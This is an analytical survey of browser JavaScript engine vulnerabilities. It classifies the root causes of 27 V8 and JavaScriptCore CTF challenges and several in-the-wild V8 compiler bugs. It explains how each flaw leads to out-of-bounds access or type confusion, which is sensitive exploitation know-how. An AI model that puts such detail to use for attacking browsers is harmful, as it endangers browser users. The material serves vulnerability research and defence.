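Competition bugs are usually easier to classify than those exploited in real attacks, because the organisers hand out the change that causes them. At DownUnderCTF 2020, players received a patched build of d8 and a file showing what the organisers had changed, according to seb-sec's *ductf2020 pwn-or-web v8 challenge* (2020). Such a file normally contains the failed assumption, and undoing the change fixes the bug.

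The 27 challenges classified below date from December 2017 to 2026. Each has a patch, an organiser's text or a player's write-up that reveals something about the flaw. The list is therefore incomplete and favours challenges that somebody solved and wrote about.

Most of the patches add or change a built-in function so that it breaks one of the engine's rules, damage an optimising compiler, or reintroduce a bug that the engine's developers had already fixed.

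### Functions that break a rule outright

The walkthrough *The Challenge* reproduces the patch for "oob", a challenge from StarCTF 2019 (also written \*CTF). The patch adds 26 lines in four files and gives arrays a new method. The method reads the element whose index equals the array's length, or writes there if given an argument. An array of length 2 has only elements 0 and 1, so the method accesses index 2, past the end of the array. In the walkthrough, that memory holds the pointer to the array's own hidden class. The bug belongs under missing checks because the method assumes that an array's length is a valid index.

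The same 26 lines contain two more mistakes. The method treats the array's storage as floating-point numbers without checking the element kind, so it misreads an array of objects. The patch also declares to TurboFan that the method returns an object, although it returns a number or `undefined`. That declaration looks accidental, and players don't need it, but it is a type inference error, so a challenge can contain more bugs than its author intended.

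The patch for picoCTF 2021's "Download Horsepower" creates the bug in 23 added lines. *picoCTF 2021* shows that they add a method that writes a new length into an array. This bug is also a missing check, because the method checks that it has received an array and a small integer but never compares the new length with the size of the storage. An ordinary assignment to `length` would have made the engine adjust the storage as well. The later bounds checks all still run, but out-of-bounds indexes can pass them because they compare the index with the false length.

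Most of the other changes in that patch remove functions from d8, including those that read files, under the comment "Remove some unintented solutions". "JITstream", a challenge from Ramadan CTF 2026, had such an unintended solution. Its patch adds a method that switches an array's map between the kind for objects and the kind for floating-point numbers without converting the contents, so it belongs under layout records. In the write-up *JITstream*, a player identified this flaw but did not need it on the organisers' server, because d8 still had a function for writing files. Capturing a flag therefore does not prove that a player exploited the injected bug.

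In JITstream, an array ends up with the wrong map, as it did in CVE-2026-85046, the September zero-day. The fix for the zero-day changed two optimising compilers, while a player can see the JITstream mistake by reading one short function.

Other added functions fail to check values that a script controls. *CSAW 2018 Final ES1337* (2019) describes a method that replaces an array element if a callback, a function supplied by the script, returns true. Scripts can also pass it a proxy, an object that intercepts operations on another object. The method then accesses the array behind the proxy directly but uses the length that the proxy reported, which may differ from the array's real length. In "vvvv8", which LUHack wrote up, the patch adds a parameter that lets a script override the element size in `copyWithin`, the method that copies one part of an array over another.

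The challenge "Chromium RCE" instead removes a protection. JavaScript programs can detach a buffer from its memory, after which nothing should use that memory through the old buffer. According to *Chromium RCE*, the patch allows the method `set` on a detached buffer. The bug's class is again a missing check. The garbage collector works correctly, although a security advisory would probably label the bug "use after free", which might suggest a fault in the collector.

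"MIP", which nine teams solved at the ZeroDays CTF finals in 2026, is closer to the bugs that compilers produce. *ZeroDays CTF Finals 2026 Writeups* (tlsbollei, 2026) shows a function that calls a script's callback on each element of an array and writes the result back. The function looks up the array's storage before the call and writes to the same storage afterwards, even though the callback may have changed the array. The V8 team's invented function goes wrong in a similar way, but its bug appears when an optimising compiler removes a check, whereas MIP's is in the engine's ordinary code, which doesn't look up the storage again after the callback. Under the coding scheme, MIP is a missing check.

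The evidence is thinner for three other challenges. The header of Hoefler's *V8 Exploitation* (2022) confirms that HITCON CTF 2022 had a V8 challenge called "Hole". The name strongly suggests that the patch exposes the hole to scripts, which would make the class a leaked internal value, but that is provisional without the patch. The patch for UTCTF 2025's "E-Corp", part of which appears in *utctf2025 ecorp v8pwn*, adds a function named `ArrayConfuse`. The name suggests type confusion, but that is a symptom rather than a root cause, so the class is unknown. The class of "Baby Array.xor" from openECSC 2024 is also unknown, because the challenge's description mentions only a method "to xor doubles", that is, to combine the bits of floating-point numbers.

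### Changes to the optimising compilers

The patch for "V9", a challenge from 34C3 in December 2017, adds 11 lines to a single file. CTFtime, a site that lists contests and write-ups, has the full patch, along with the organisers' claim that they had made V8 "even faster".

The patch changes TurboFan's redundancy elimination, which deletes a check if an earlier check on the same value already guarantees the result. Before the patch, it covered checks such as whether a value is a number or a string, which need to run only once because the result never changes for a given value. The patch also lets it delete checks of an object's hidden class, even though the hidden class can change when other code modifies the object.

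The added lines delete the later check only if it would accept every hidden class that the earlier one accepted. This would be correct if nothing happened between the two checks. As itszn notes in *34c3ctf V9 Exploit*, the comparison does not detect whether the array's type has changed in the meantime. If a function reads an array, calls other code and reads the array again, the second read has no check and may use an out-of-date layout.

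V9 is a side-effect modelling bug because the first check was correct when it ran, but a later operation made it out of date. In CVE-2018-17463, a real V8 bug that Phrack describes, the compiler's record of an operation's side effects was wrong, and the fix corrected it.

The patch in Google CTF 2018's "Just-In-Time" challenge introduces an arithmetic bug rather than corrupting object layouts. The challenge's author, Stephen Röttger, added an optimisation pass that combines two additions of constants into one. According to *Introduction to TurboFan* (2019), the pass replaces `x + 1 + 1` with `x + 2`. These expressions can give different results in JavaScript because its numbers are 64-bit floating-point values with 53 significant bits. They can represent every whole number up to 2^53 (9,007,199,254,740,992), but just above that they can represent only even numbers, so the engine rounds the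 odd ones.

| Step | Adding 1 twice | Adding 2 once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | 9,007,199,254,740,992 |
| After the first addition | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | 9,007,199,254,740,994 |
| After the second addition | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | (none) |
| After subtracting 9,007,199,254,740,990 | 2 | 4 |

Adding 1 should give a number ending in 993, but this format can't represent that number, so the result rounds back to the starting value. The same happens when 1 is added again. Adding 2 at once gives an exact result.

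A wrong sum can corrupt memory here only because TurboFan calculates ranges before the new pass runs, and the pass does not recalculate them. For the program in the table, the compiler still uses a range with a maximum of 2. If the program uses the result as an index into an array of four elements, whose last valid index is 3, the compiler removes the bounds check because an index within that range would always pass. The machine code then accesses index 4.

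If the pass had recalculated the ranges, the program would still have computed a wrong number, but it would have kept its bounds check. But the earliest failed assumption is that merging two additions never changes the result. The pass would be safe if it merged additions only when every sum involved stays within 2^53. The coding scheme has no class for faulty algebra, and the bug belongs under range analysis because a number leaves the range the compiler calculated for it.

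According to a player's notes hosted by Chaitin, the compiler removes a check of an object's layout in V9 and a check of an array's bounds in Just-In-Time. Just-In-Time came with a separate patch that switched off Chrome's outer sandbox, and the V9 server also ran Chromium with the sandbox disabled, according to *v9*, saelo's repository of challenge files.

V8's developers have hardened TurboFan against range errors, so organisers who still want one in a challenge may have to remove a defence first. The patch for UIUCTF's "shouldve-had-a-v8" disables a line that sets a new array's length to a safe constant. According to a comment in V8's source, the line protects against "a potential typer bug". *UIUCTF shouldve-had-a-v8 Browser Challenge Mini Writeup* shows that the patch also changes the typer, the part of TurboFan that calculates types and ranges. The bug is provisionally classified as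 a range error. Players who solve the challenge have exploited an engine with less protection than the one in Chrome.

A compiler patch can be as small as one line. *turbofan BCE exploit* describes a 2019 challenge in which the organisers made such a change to the part of TurboFan that simplifies machine-level operations. The compiler then removed a bounds check, which allowed an access one element past the end of an array. Many different one-line changes could lead to that result, so the exact bug class is unknown.

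picoCTF 2021's "Turboflan" appears to remove a layout check altogether. A write-up on CTFtime that fits this challenge, though it does not name it, reports that TurboFan no longer deoptimises when it meets an object with a different map. The compiler therefore treats the feedback from earlier calls as a fact about all later ones. This is provisionally type inference. It is an odd member of the class, since the compiler has not reasoned its way to a wrong type and only lacks the check that would have tested its guess.

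### Fixed bugs that organisers put back

Organisers can also base a challenge on a real bug. "Krautflare", from 35C3 in December 2018, uses a bug involving `Math.expm1`, which calculates e^x − 1. JavaScript has two zeros, 0 and −0, and `Math.expm1(-0)` returns −0. tourpran's *Optimizations Analysis* traces the bug to TurboFan's typing phase, which mishandles this case. If the compiler rules out −0 as a result, it can decide a later test for −0 at compile time and get it wrong. The bug belongs under range analysis because the actual result lies outside the set of results that the compiler calculated.

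Turning a misplaced minus sign into memory corruption takes some ingenuity. According to the Chinese write-up *35c3 CTF expm1*, people at first considered the original bug unexploitable. The organisers' description on CTFtime linked to a Project Zero report, which they called a "rough walkthrough" of exploiting it. They also warned that the challenge was hard, and said they had made it for people who had asked for a hard one in a survey.

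Dreamhack, a Korean training site, later reused the Krautflare bug in an introductory challenge for people with no experience of browser exploitation. The challenge's author expected anyone with slight knowledge of V8 to find it "REALLY easy". It reverts two commits, one that hardened V8 and the one that fixed the bug. Players could study old solutions to Krautflare, although these no longer worked because V8 had changed in the three years between the challenges. The new challenge was much easier despite having the same root cause. Any ranking of AI systems by the difficulty of the challenges they solve will therefore partly measure how much people had published about each bug.

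"roll a d8", from PlaidCTF 2018, also used a real V8 bug. A routine that sets an array's length could set it larger than the array's storage, much as in Download Horsepower. This bug is provisionally classified as a missing check in a runtime function. "ezv8 revenge", from bi0sCTF 2024, put CVE-2020-6418 back into a V8 version from December 2023. That bug is provisionally classified as a side-effect error in TurboFan.

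Google's v8CTF has no injected bug. Zellic's *pwning v8ctf* describes an entry that exploited CVE-2025-2135, a real V8 flaw. Although v8CTF is called a contest, its bugs are grouped here with other real bugs.

### JavaScriptCore challenges

The available write-ups cover far fewer competition bugs in JavaScriptCore than in V8. The organisers of 35C3 described "WebKid" as an optimisation inspired by V8 that made certain small benchmarks 0.0001% faster, according to *35c3 webkid*. They rated its difficulty as medium. The patch may have changed the code that deletes properties, which would place the bug under layout records, but the description isn't detailed enough to confirm this, so its class remains unknown.

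"DeadlyFastGraph", from InCTF International 2021, is better documented. Its patch changes JavaScriptCore's DFG compiler, which plays a role similar to that of V8's optimising compilers. *DeadlyFastGraph* (2021) reports that the patch removes a single check of an object's structure, or hidden class. The change is in a phase that deletes checks the compiler has proved redundant. *InCTFi21 DeadlyFastGraph* (2021) calls it a "backdoor" that lets a script bypass one check. The compiled code then assumes the object's structure without checking it, so the bug is provisionally classed as type inference, like Turboflan. Four teams solved the challenge.

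The same author, d4rk_kn1gh7, made another JavaScriptCore challenge with a range error. A bitwise AND keeps only the bits that two numbers have in common. The patched compiler assumed that the result was at least 1, but it is 0 when they have none. One team solved the challenge. The mistake is easy to understand, so the difficulty must have been in exploiting it.

### Garbage-collector, parser and WebAssembly challenges

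Contests sometimes use less familiar kinds of bug, and several of the examples are recent. "osu-v8", from osu!gaming CTF 2024, uses a garbage collection bug. According to *osu v8*, the challenge's patch reverses the fix for CVE-2022-1310, in which V8 omitted a write barrier, and disables some of d8's built-in functions. The player identified the CVE from the patch. This is a drawback of reintroducing an old bug, because anyone who recognises it can look up the original fix and any existing analysis.

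Midnight Sun CTF's "justcause", from 2026, changes how V8 reads WebAssembly. A module consists of sections in a fixed order. According to a write-up on CTFtime, imports must come before functions, and exports before code. The patch removes the order check from the streaming parser, which processes a module as it arrives. V8 still checks the order when it compiles a module in the ordinary way. The patch breaks the assumption that once V8 has read a section that fixes part of the module's layout, no later section can change that part. The bug fits best in the parsing and bytecode class, although the definition of that class has to cover WebAssembly's binary format as well as JavaScript source.

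The CrewCTF 2025 challenge "wherechall" changes Liftoff, V8's fast baseline compiler for WebAssembly, rather than the WebAssembly parser. The change is in the code for filling part of an array (*wherechall*, 2025). The affected lines add the starting index to the number of elements, presumably to compare the sum with the array's length. If the patch weakens that comparison, the bug is an ordinary bounds error in WebAssembly, and solving the challenge requires no knowledge of how the two type systems fit together. The bug's class remains unknown until the whole patch is checked.

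Google CTF 2022's "d8" concerns bytecode, which V8 can save in a code cache to avoid compiling the same script again. The player had to produce such a cache, and *Google CTF 2022 d8* (2022) reports that V8's documentation named functions missing from the given version. The player also had to create the cache after running the script, because V8 compiles some functions only when a script calls them. The challenge provisionally belongs under parsing and bytecode, since the interpreter relies on the numbers in bytecode instructions. But a web page normally supplies source text and V8 generates the bytecode itself, so the challenge provides little evidence about mistakes in V8's own parser.

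One challenge, "Date" from KITCTFCTF 2022, has no root cause to classify because the organisers switched on an interface that lets a script corrupt V8's heap at will. They also switched on the V8 sandbox. According to a write-up on CTFtime, players could already read and write anywhere in that heap at the start and had to escape it. The challenge therefore tests only the stages of an attack that come after the bug.

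### The 27 challenges by class

A line count appears only where the diff confirms it, and it covers only the lines that create the bug.

| Challenge | What goes wrong | Lines | Root-cause class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34C3 (2017), "V9" | Compiler deletes layout checks despite side effects | 11 added | Compiler: side-effect modelling |
| PlaidCTF 2018, "roll a d8" | Array length can exceed its storage | Real bug | Runtime: missing check (provisional) |
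| Google CTF 2018, "Just-In-Time" | Merged additions round differently | – | Compiler: range analysis |
| CSAW 2018, "ES1337" | Method trusts a proxy's length | – | Runtime: missing check |
| 35C3 (2018), "Krautflare" | Compiler mishandles −0 | – | Compiler: range analysis |
| 35C3 (2018), "WebKid" (JavaScriptCore) | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| StarCTF 2019, "oob" | Method uses the length as an index | 26 added | Runtime: missing check |
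| 2019 challenge in *turbofan BCE exploit* | Compiler simplifies an operation wrongly | 1 changed | Unknown compiler class |
| picoCTF 2021, "Download Horsepower" | Method sets any length | 23 added | Runtime: missing check |
| picoCTF 2021, "Turboflan" | Compiler omits a layout check | – | Compiler: type inference (provisional) |
| InCTF International 2021, "DeadlyFastGraph" (JavaScriptCore) | Compiler omits a layout check | – | Compiler: type inference (provisional) |
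| UIUCTF, "shouldve-had-a-v8" | Altered typer, with a defence disabled | – | Compiler: range analysis (provisional) |
| Google CTF 2022, "d8" | Interpreter relies on cached bytecode | – | Parsing and bytecode (provisional) |
| HITCON CTF 2022, "Hole" | Script apparently receives the hole | – | Runtime: leaked internal value (provisional) |
| KITCTFCTF 2022, "Date" | Script may corrupt the heap by design | No bug | None |
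| bi0sCTF 2024, "ezv8 revenge" | CVE-2020-6418 returns | – | Compiler: side-effect modelling (provisional) |
| osu!gaming CTF 2024, "osu-v8" | CVE-2022-1310 returns | – | Garbage collection |
| openECSC 2024, "Baby Array.xor" | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| UTCTF 2025, "E-Corp" | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| CrewCTF 2025, "wherechall" | Altered array filling in WebAssembly | – | Unknown |
| ZeroDays CTF 2026, "MIP" | Method ignores changes made by a callback | – | Runtime: missing check |
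| Midnight Sun CTF 2026, "justcause" | Parser accepts sections out of order | – | Parsing and bytecode |
| Ramadan CTF 2026, "JITstream" | Method changes a map but not the contents | – | Runtime: layout records |
| "Chromium RCE" | Method accepts a detached buffer | – | Runtime: missing check |
| "vvvv8" | Script overrides the element size | – | Runtime: missing check |
| Dreamhack challenge | Same bug as Krautflare | – | Compiler: range analysis |
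| Bitwise-AND challenge (JavaScriptCore) | Compiler excludes 0 from a range | – | Compiler: range analysis |

Seven of the 27 are missing checks in runtime functions, and five are range errors, two of which share one bug. The class of another five is unknown. Even if all of those were missing checks in runtime functions, that class would account for only 12 of the 27.

### Why authors choose these bugs

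Authors rarely explain their choices, but the conditions of a contest explain much about them. A challenge that nobody solves is of little use for ranking teams, and many contests last a weekend. osu!gaming CTF 2024 ran for exactly 48 hours, according to the times in *osu!gaming CTF 2024 Writeup (Mainly Crypto and Reverse)* (2024), and offered challenges in other subjects at the same time. In that time a team has to understand the bug, build an exploit and make it work on someone else's machine.

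Even an apparently simple bug can take most of a weekend to exploit. Six players solved "Baby Array.xor" in openECSC, a contest that lasted longer than a weekend, the first on 15 May 2024 and the sixth on 19 May. The sixth solver's write-up, *Exploiting V8 at openECSC* (rebane2001, 2024), divides most V8 exploits into a first stage that is specific to the bug and a second that follows a common pattern. The second stage is long, so a challenge author who wants players to finish in a weekend has a reason to keep the bug simple.

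The diff makes the bug much easier to find. V8 is far too large for a team to audit in two days, but anyone can read the 11 lines of V9 or the 26 lines of "oob". Providing a short diff favours bugs whose whole cause fits in a small change, such as a missing comparison or one wrong entry in a compiler's list of redundant checks. If a bug depends on several distant parts of the engine that are each reasonable on their own, the challenge author would have to find or build that combination first, and players would need much longer to understand it. The easiest way to get such a bug is to put back a real one, but players can then look it up.

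Reliability matters because the exploit usually has to work on the organisers' server, which players cannot inspect. The V9 server gave each browser two processor cores, 8 GB of memory and a limited running time. An out-of-range array access behaves the same way on almost every attempt. An exploit for a missing write barrier needs the garbage collector to run at the right moment, and that timing can vary with the machine and with what else the script has allocated. "osu-v8" shows that authors can build a workable challenge around such a bug, but they have to test more to be sure that a correct solution will succeed.

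Google's 2018 finals avoided part of this problem by giving the flag for Just-In-Time to teams that could demonstrate a working exploit on Sunday evening, according to the organisers' text on CTFtime. Few contests can judge every solution in person, so most use a server.

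## Exploited V8 bugs in the optimising compilers

Attackers don't have to finish in a weekend, as many competitors do, and they can keep several bugs in reserve. In early 2020, Project Zero discovered servers that one such attacker used to send exploits to visitors of certain websites (a "watering hole" attack). Glazunov found that every bug the attacker used against Chrome's renderer was in one of V8's JIT compilers.

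| Bug | What the compiler got wrong | Chrome versions attacked | Status when discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-5070 | Whether two references could point to the same object | 37–58 | N-day; no proof of earlier use as a zero-day |
| CVE-2019-5782 | The range of a function's argument count | 63–67 | N-day; probably a zero-day earlier |
| CVE-2019-13764 | The range of a loop variable | 69–79 | N-day; probably a zero-day earlier |
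| CVE-2020-6418 | Whether creating one object can change another | 60–63, 68–72, 78–80 | Zero-day |

The dates and the changes between exploit versions are evidence that two of the n-days had once been zero-days. For example, a minor change in Chrome 64 broke the attacker's exploit for CVE-2020-6418. The attacker could have worked around the change in an obvious way, but instead switched to CVE-2019-5782, which Chrome did not fix until version 72. There is no similar evidence for CVE-2017-5070, and the attacker may have written the exploits for it after the bug became public.

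The attacker later returned to CVE-2020-6418 twice, each time after another bug had stopped working. Glazunov describes most JIT bugs as almost interchangeable, so an attacker can replace one with another without starting again. He adds that JIT bugs usually give an attacker more control than ordinary memory errors in C++ code.

Glazunov wrote that, apart from its reliability, the attacker's exploit for CVE-2019-13764 was not very different from those enthusiasts had written for JavaScript challenges at CTFs in 2019. This supports treating CTF results as evidence about real attacks, but only for range errors, which were already popular with challenge authors. He expected that so much attention to JIT bugs might push attackers towards other classes of bug.

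### Side-effect modelling

When TurboFan compiles a call to an array method such as `pop`, it needs to know the array's map. One of its functions searches back through the operations before the call and returns a list of possible maps. *CVE-2020-6418* (Groß and Glazunov, 2020) explains that this result can be reliable or unreliable. If it is reliable, the object is certain to have one of the listed maps when the code runs. If it is unreliable, the object had one of them earlier but its map may have changed since, so the compiler must add a check or register a dependency.

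The function should mark its answer as unreliable whenever it passes an operation that could change objects. But it made an exception for the operation that creates a new object, as long as the new object was not the one in question. This exception was safe only if creating one object left all others unchanged.

That assumption is false in JavaScript. Creating an object can involve looking up a property on another object that the script supplies. If that other object is a proxy, the lookup runs the script's own code, which can change the array's element kind. The compiled call to `pop` then treats a floating-point number as a pointer.

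The fix added one line, which marks the answer as unreliable after any such object creation, so the compiled code keeps its check. TurboFan's record of side effects correctly listed object creation as an operation that can change things, and only the function with the special case ignored this. Groß and Glazunov could not think of another side-effect bug quite like this one. Their analysis also confirms the bug class of bi0sCTF's "ezv8 revenge", which reused the bug.

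CVE-2017-5070 was in Crankshaft, the compiler that V8 used before TurboFan. Crankshaft assumed that a constant reference and a non-constant reference could not point to the same object. A write through one reference could therefore change an array's element kind without changing what the compiler had recorded about the other. The compiler then removed a later check of the same array as redundant. Glazunov shows that the fix allows this assumption only when both references are constants.

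The first check was correct when it ran, but the write then made its result out of date. The bug therefore belongs under side-effect modelling, even though the faulty code compared references.

The same mistake came back in TurboFan years later. Sakura's *Fuzzing to Zero-Day* traces CVE-2025-2135 to a function that infers maps but does not account for two references to the same object when handling a newly introduced operation. The function has nearly the same name as the one in CVE-2020-6418 and apparently does the same job. The count below excludes this bug because Sakura's team used it in v8CTF.

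### Range analysis

CVE-2019-5782 is the simpler of the attacker's two range errors. TurboFan set the range for a function's argument count at 0 to 65,534. Ordinary calls stay within that range, but a script can exceed it by calling a function through `apply`, which takes the arguments from an array and does not enforce the same limit. The compiler could then remove a bounds check that depended on the argument count. The fix widened the range. Qixun Zhao, who had also reported CVE-2017-5070, used this bug at the Tianfu Cup hacking contest and reported it in November 2018.

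CVE-2019-13764 concerns TurboFan's rule for the range of a loop variable that grows by some increment on each iteration. If the loop continues while the variable is less than a bound, the minimum is the smallest starting value, and the maximum is usually the bound minus 1, plus the largest increment. For example, a variable that starts at 0 and grows by 3 while it is less than 10 takes the values 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the rule correctly gives a maximum of 10 − 1 + 3 = 12.

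The compiler uses this rule only for integers. But TurboFan's definition of an integer includes plus and minus infinity but not NaN, JavaScript's value for an undefined numerical result. Adding two integers therefore does not always give an integer, because the sum of plus infinity and minus infinity is NaN. If a variable starts at minus infinity and increases by infinity, it becomes NaN after one step, while the compiler still treats it as an integer within the calculated range.

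V8's developers needed three patches to fix this. The first made the compiler skip the rule if the starting value plus the increment could be NaN. As Glazunov points out, that check overlooks loops that change the increment as they run. A variable can start at an ordinary number, reach minus infinity and then have plus infinity added to it, which gives NaN. After Project Zero reported this in February 2020, the second patch made the compiler skip the rule whenever the increment could be infinite.

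The second patch also created a new security bug by moving a shortcut that gave the variable the type of its starting value whenever the increment was zero. After the move, the shortcut ran before the test that the starting value was an integer. This was unsafe because adding or subtracting zero can change a value's type in JavaScript. For example, subtracting zero from the string "30" gives the number 30. The third patch removed the shortcut, and the developers added a verifier that compares the rule's result with a more cautious calculation.

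The developers also had to extend their hardening of bounds checks, because TurboFan can express such a check in two ways and the original hardening protected only one. A blog post by Jeremy Fetiveau had already explained the gap, but the attacker used a different method, possibly because the exploit was older than the post.

### Number conversion

A processor stores a 32-bit integer as a pattern of bits and does not record whether the number is signed. If the first bit is 1 and the rest are 0, the pattern means 2,147,483,648 as an unsigned number and −2,147,483,648 as a signed one. When the compiler moves the number into a 64-bit register, the 32 new bits should all be 0 if the number is unsigned and copies of the first bit if it is signed.

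In CVE-2021-21220, TurboFan filled in the upper bits wrongly when it widened a 32-bit number to 64 bits. *Understanding the Root Cause of CVE-2021-21220* (Lotfi, 2021) follows the value through the compiler's phases. The script combines an unsigned number with 0 using exclusive or, which leaves the bits unchanged but, in JavaScript, produces a signed result. TurboFan removes the operation because it doesn't change the bits, so the widening step receives the original unsigned number. That step was supposed to handle only signed numbers, but it used the input's type to choose the new bits and filled them with zeros. After the script adds 1, the interpreter's result is −2,147,483,647 and the compiled code's is 2,147,483,649.

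The bug came from the false assumption that the input's type shows how to widen it. The developers changed the widening step, which now always treats its input as signed. The step that removed the operation was arguably also at fault, since it changed the type. But changing the widening step was probably the better choice, because Lotfi names two other operations whose removal leads to the same error.

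CVE-2021-21224 came from the opposite mistake. *Root Cause Analysis of CVE-2021-21224* explains that TurboFan incorrectly truncated 64-bit integers to 32 bits. As an unsigned 32-bit integer, 4,294,967,295 has every bit set to 1, which code expecting a signed integer reads as −1. The fix allows unsigned numbers to be truncated only where the code that uses the result requires no type check.

The coding scheme has no class for number conversion. Both bugs belong under range analysis because each produces a number outside the range that the compiler calculated for it. Google CTF's "Just-In-Time", which has a faulty addition, belongs there for the same reason.

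The two bugs also show how quickly a zero-day can become an n-day. Bruno Keith and Niklas Baumstark won $100,000 at the 2021 Pwn2Own contest by using CVE-2021-21220 against Chrome and Edge. Google fixed the bug in Chrome on 13 April and said that an exploit existed in the wild. The fix had been in V8's public source code since the day before, along with a regression test, a short script that checks whether the bug is still there. Such a test also shows readers how to reach the bug, and researchers soon published an exploit based on it.

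Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes attacks on 14 and 15 April. Some victims had already installed the update of 13 April, so Kaspersky does not think the attackers used CVE-2021-21220. It suspects CVE-2021-21224, for which someone published an exploit on 14 April. Chrome users did not receive the fix until 20 April, and Kaspersky suspects that the attackers could use the public regression test for this bug as well. If so, the bug counts as a zero-day because the stable release did not yet include the fix, but the attackers had as much information as people who work on n-days.

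### Layouts that the engine should have tracked

At least three exploited bugs belong to the dependencies class, in which V8 fails to discard compiled code after a fact the code relies on has changed.

The first, CVE-2021-30632, involves global variables. V8 calls a map stable if it has recorded no move from that map to another. When a global variable holds an object with a stable map, compiled code can read the variable without checking the object. This code depends on V8 discarding it if the map becomes unstable or if a script assigns to the variable in the ordinary way. An assignment made by compiled code does not cause V8 to discard it, because the assigning code checks the new object's map itself.

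In *CVE-2021-30632*, Mo explains how two compiled functions can conflict. TurboFan compiles the first function, which assigns to a variable, when the variable's object has an unstable map, A. This function accepts only objects with map A. The variable's object then changes to map B, which is stable, and TurboFan compiles a second function that reads the variable and relies on map B. When the first function runs again, it stores another object with map A. Its check passes and map B is still stable, so V8 discards neither function. The second function then reads the new object as if it had map B.

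V8's developers had considered the unstable case. GitHub's *Chrome in-the-wild bug analysis*, Mo's longer account, quotes a source code comment in which they called the assignment safe because "it merely prolongs the limbo state that we are in already". This is true of the function that makes the assignment, but it overlooks assumptions TurboFan may have made in the meantime when compiling a second function. After the fix, TurboFan does not optimise such an assignment if the map is unstable. If the map is stable, TurboFan registers a dependency, and V8 discards the compiled function when an object changes from map A to another map.

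CVE-2020-16009, which Google fixed in November 2020, involves deprecated maps, which V8 has marked for objects to stop using in favour of a different map. Compiled code that moves an object to a new map normally depends on that map not being deprecated. TurboFan omitted this dependency for maps it classified as impossible to deprecate, which in the standard 64-bit build were those whose fields held only floating-point numbers or general values. Groß (2021) found that V8 could still deprecate such a map by accident in certain situations. The existing compiled code then kept using it. Groß links to the fix without describing it, so it is unclear whether the developers corrected the classification or prevented the accidental deprecation.

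The third bug, CVE-2022-3723, depends on garbage collection. V8 records what type of object each field holds. If a field always holds objects with one particular map, compiled code can skip the check on them. When no object with that map remains, the collector may remove the map, and V8 then records the field's type as "None". V8 doesn't discard the compiled code then, because no object remains that the code could mishandle. It relies on the next write to the field to change the recorded type from "None" to "Any", which causes V8 to discard the code.

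Every write to such a field therefore has to go through the slower runtime code that updates the record. TurboFan applied this rule to ordinary writes but not to writes that fill in a field while creating an object from a literal, the notation that lists an object's properties in braces. As a result, old compiled code could remain in use and misread the new object. The fix prevents TurboFan from optimising any write to a field whose type is "None".

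According to Groß, his colleague Glazunov later found a similar bug involving arrays, CVE-2022-4906. Removing field type tracking would have prevented CVE-2022-3723 but not CVE-2022-4906, and would have slowed V8 considerably. Attackers used CVE-2022-3723 as the first of three bugs. GitHub's *Getting RCE in Chrome with incorrect side effect in the JIT compiler* (2023) lists the other two as an escape from Chrome's outer sandbox and an operating system kernel flaw.

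### Type inference and a lost write barrier

V8 stores some numbers as small integers, which need no write barrier, and others as separate objects on the heap, which do. Tiszka's *CVE-2021-4102* describes a bug in which TurboFan left out a barrier that a later optimisation made necessary. The compiled code at first converted each value to a plain integer and then to a small integer before storing it in a field, so TurboFan correctly omitted the barrier. A later pass treated the two conversions as cancelling out and removed both. But the original value could be a number object, in which case the code stored a pointer to the object without notifying the garbage collector.

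The compiler wrongly assumed that the stored value was a small integer. The machine code never converted the value to a small integer, so the bug belongs under type inference by the rule for missing barriers. The fix stopped the later pass from removing that pair of conversions. Tiszka calls the bug simple but hard to reach, because it appears only if the compiler visits its operations in one particular order.

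This was the first V8 bug of its kind in which a late compiler pass invalidated an earlier decision about write barriers. Tiszka also lists later bugs with a missing write barrier, including one that researchers from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 found in Maglev. CVE-2026-3910, the small-integer mistake in Maglev, appears to be another. Its classification as a type inference bug remains provisional, as does that of CVE-2026-85046, the array-sorting bug.

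### Objects that the compiler leaves out

If a function creates an object that nothing outside the function uses, the compiler can avoid allocating the object and keep its contents in registers. Escape analysis is the part of the compiler that decides when this is possible. The compiler also keeps enough information to rebuild the object if the program needs it later.

In *CVE-2022-1364*, Groß describes two situations in which V8 rebuilds objects. One is deoptimisation, when the interpreter takes over and needs all the objects. The other is a stack trace, the list of running functions that accompanies an error. JavaScript code can use a stack trace to get the object a function was working on, so V8 has to rebuild that object while the compiled function keeps running. If a script requests the object twice, V8 rebuilds it twice, and the script gets two objects where there should be one.

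V8's developers had documented this as a correctness bug. It became a security bug because escape analysis can leave out an object that holds a function's arguments but keep the storage for those arguments. Both rebuilt objects then use the same storage. V8 forbids such sharing for arrays and similar objects unless it copies the storage before the first change. When a script deletes an element through one object, V8 puts the hole in its place and marks that object as holey. The other object is still marked as packed, so reading the same element through it returns the hole to the script.

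The fix makes escape analysis treat the object a function is called on as escaping, so the compiler must create it normally. A follow-up patch forbids rebuilding objects for stack traces, which also fixes the original correctness bug. The coding scheme needs a further class for bugs in which the compiler wrongly assumes that omitting an object or a write does not affect the program. "Type inference" does not fit this bug because the compiler did not get a type wrong, and "leaked internal value" describes only the bug's consequence.

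### Wrong code without a crash

In most of these bugs, V8 compiles a function incorrectly, but nothing visible happens at that point. The compiled function may give correct results for almost every input. Even when it fails, it may just produce a wrong number, which leads to memory corruption only if other code relies on it being correct.

Lotfi's test for CVE-2021-21220 prints one number when the interpreter runs the function and another after compilation, and the program continues normally. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would discard this test.

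Side-effect errors can be even less visible. Groß and Glazunov write that these errors normally cause no observable misbehaviour unless the compiler has special instrumentation, and therefore think that whoever found CVE-2020-6418 probably did so by reading the code. Groß and Tiszka suspect the same of CVE-2022-3723 and CVE-2021-4102, although Groß also considers fuzzing aimed at the right part of the compiler possible.

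The dependency bugs spread the error over several pieces of code. In CVE-2021-30632, the function that assigns to the variable works as intended, and the one that misreads the object was correct when TurboFan compiled it, so testing either function alone would not reveal the bug. In CVE-2021-4102, the code stores a valid number object, and the engine fails only after the garbage collector frees that object, which may happen long after the function responsible has finished.

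This distance can mislead experts. Mo had read the faulty code for CVE-2021-30632 several times without finding a security problem, and was still not convinced there was one after seeing the patch. He studied the bug properly only after Google announced that attackers were using it, and then needed a few hours to work out how to exploit it. V8's engineers first rated CVE-2019-13764 as low severity because the reported test only reached a deliberate crash that V8 uses to stop safely. They raised the rating to high after an internal discussion.

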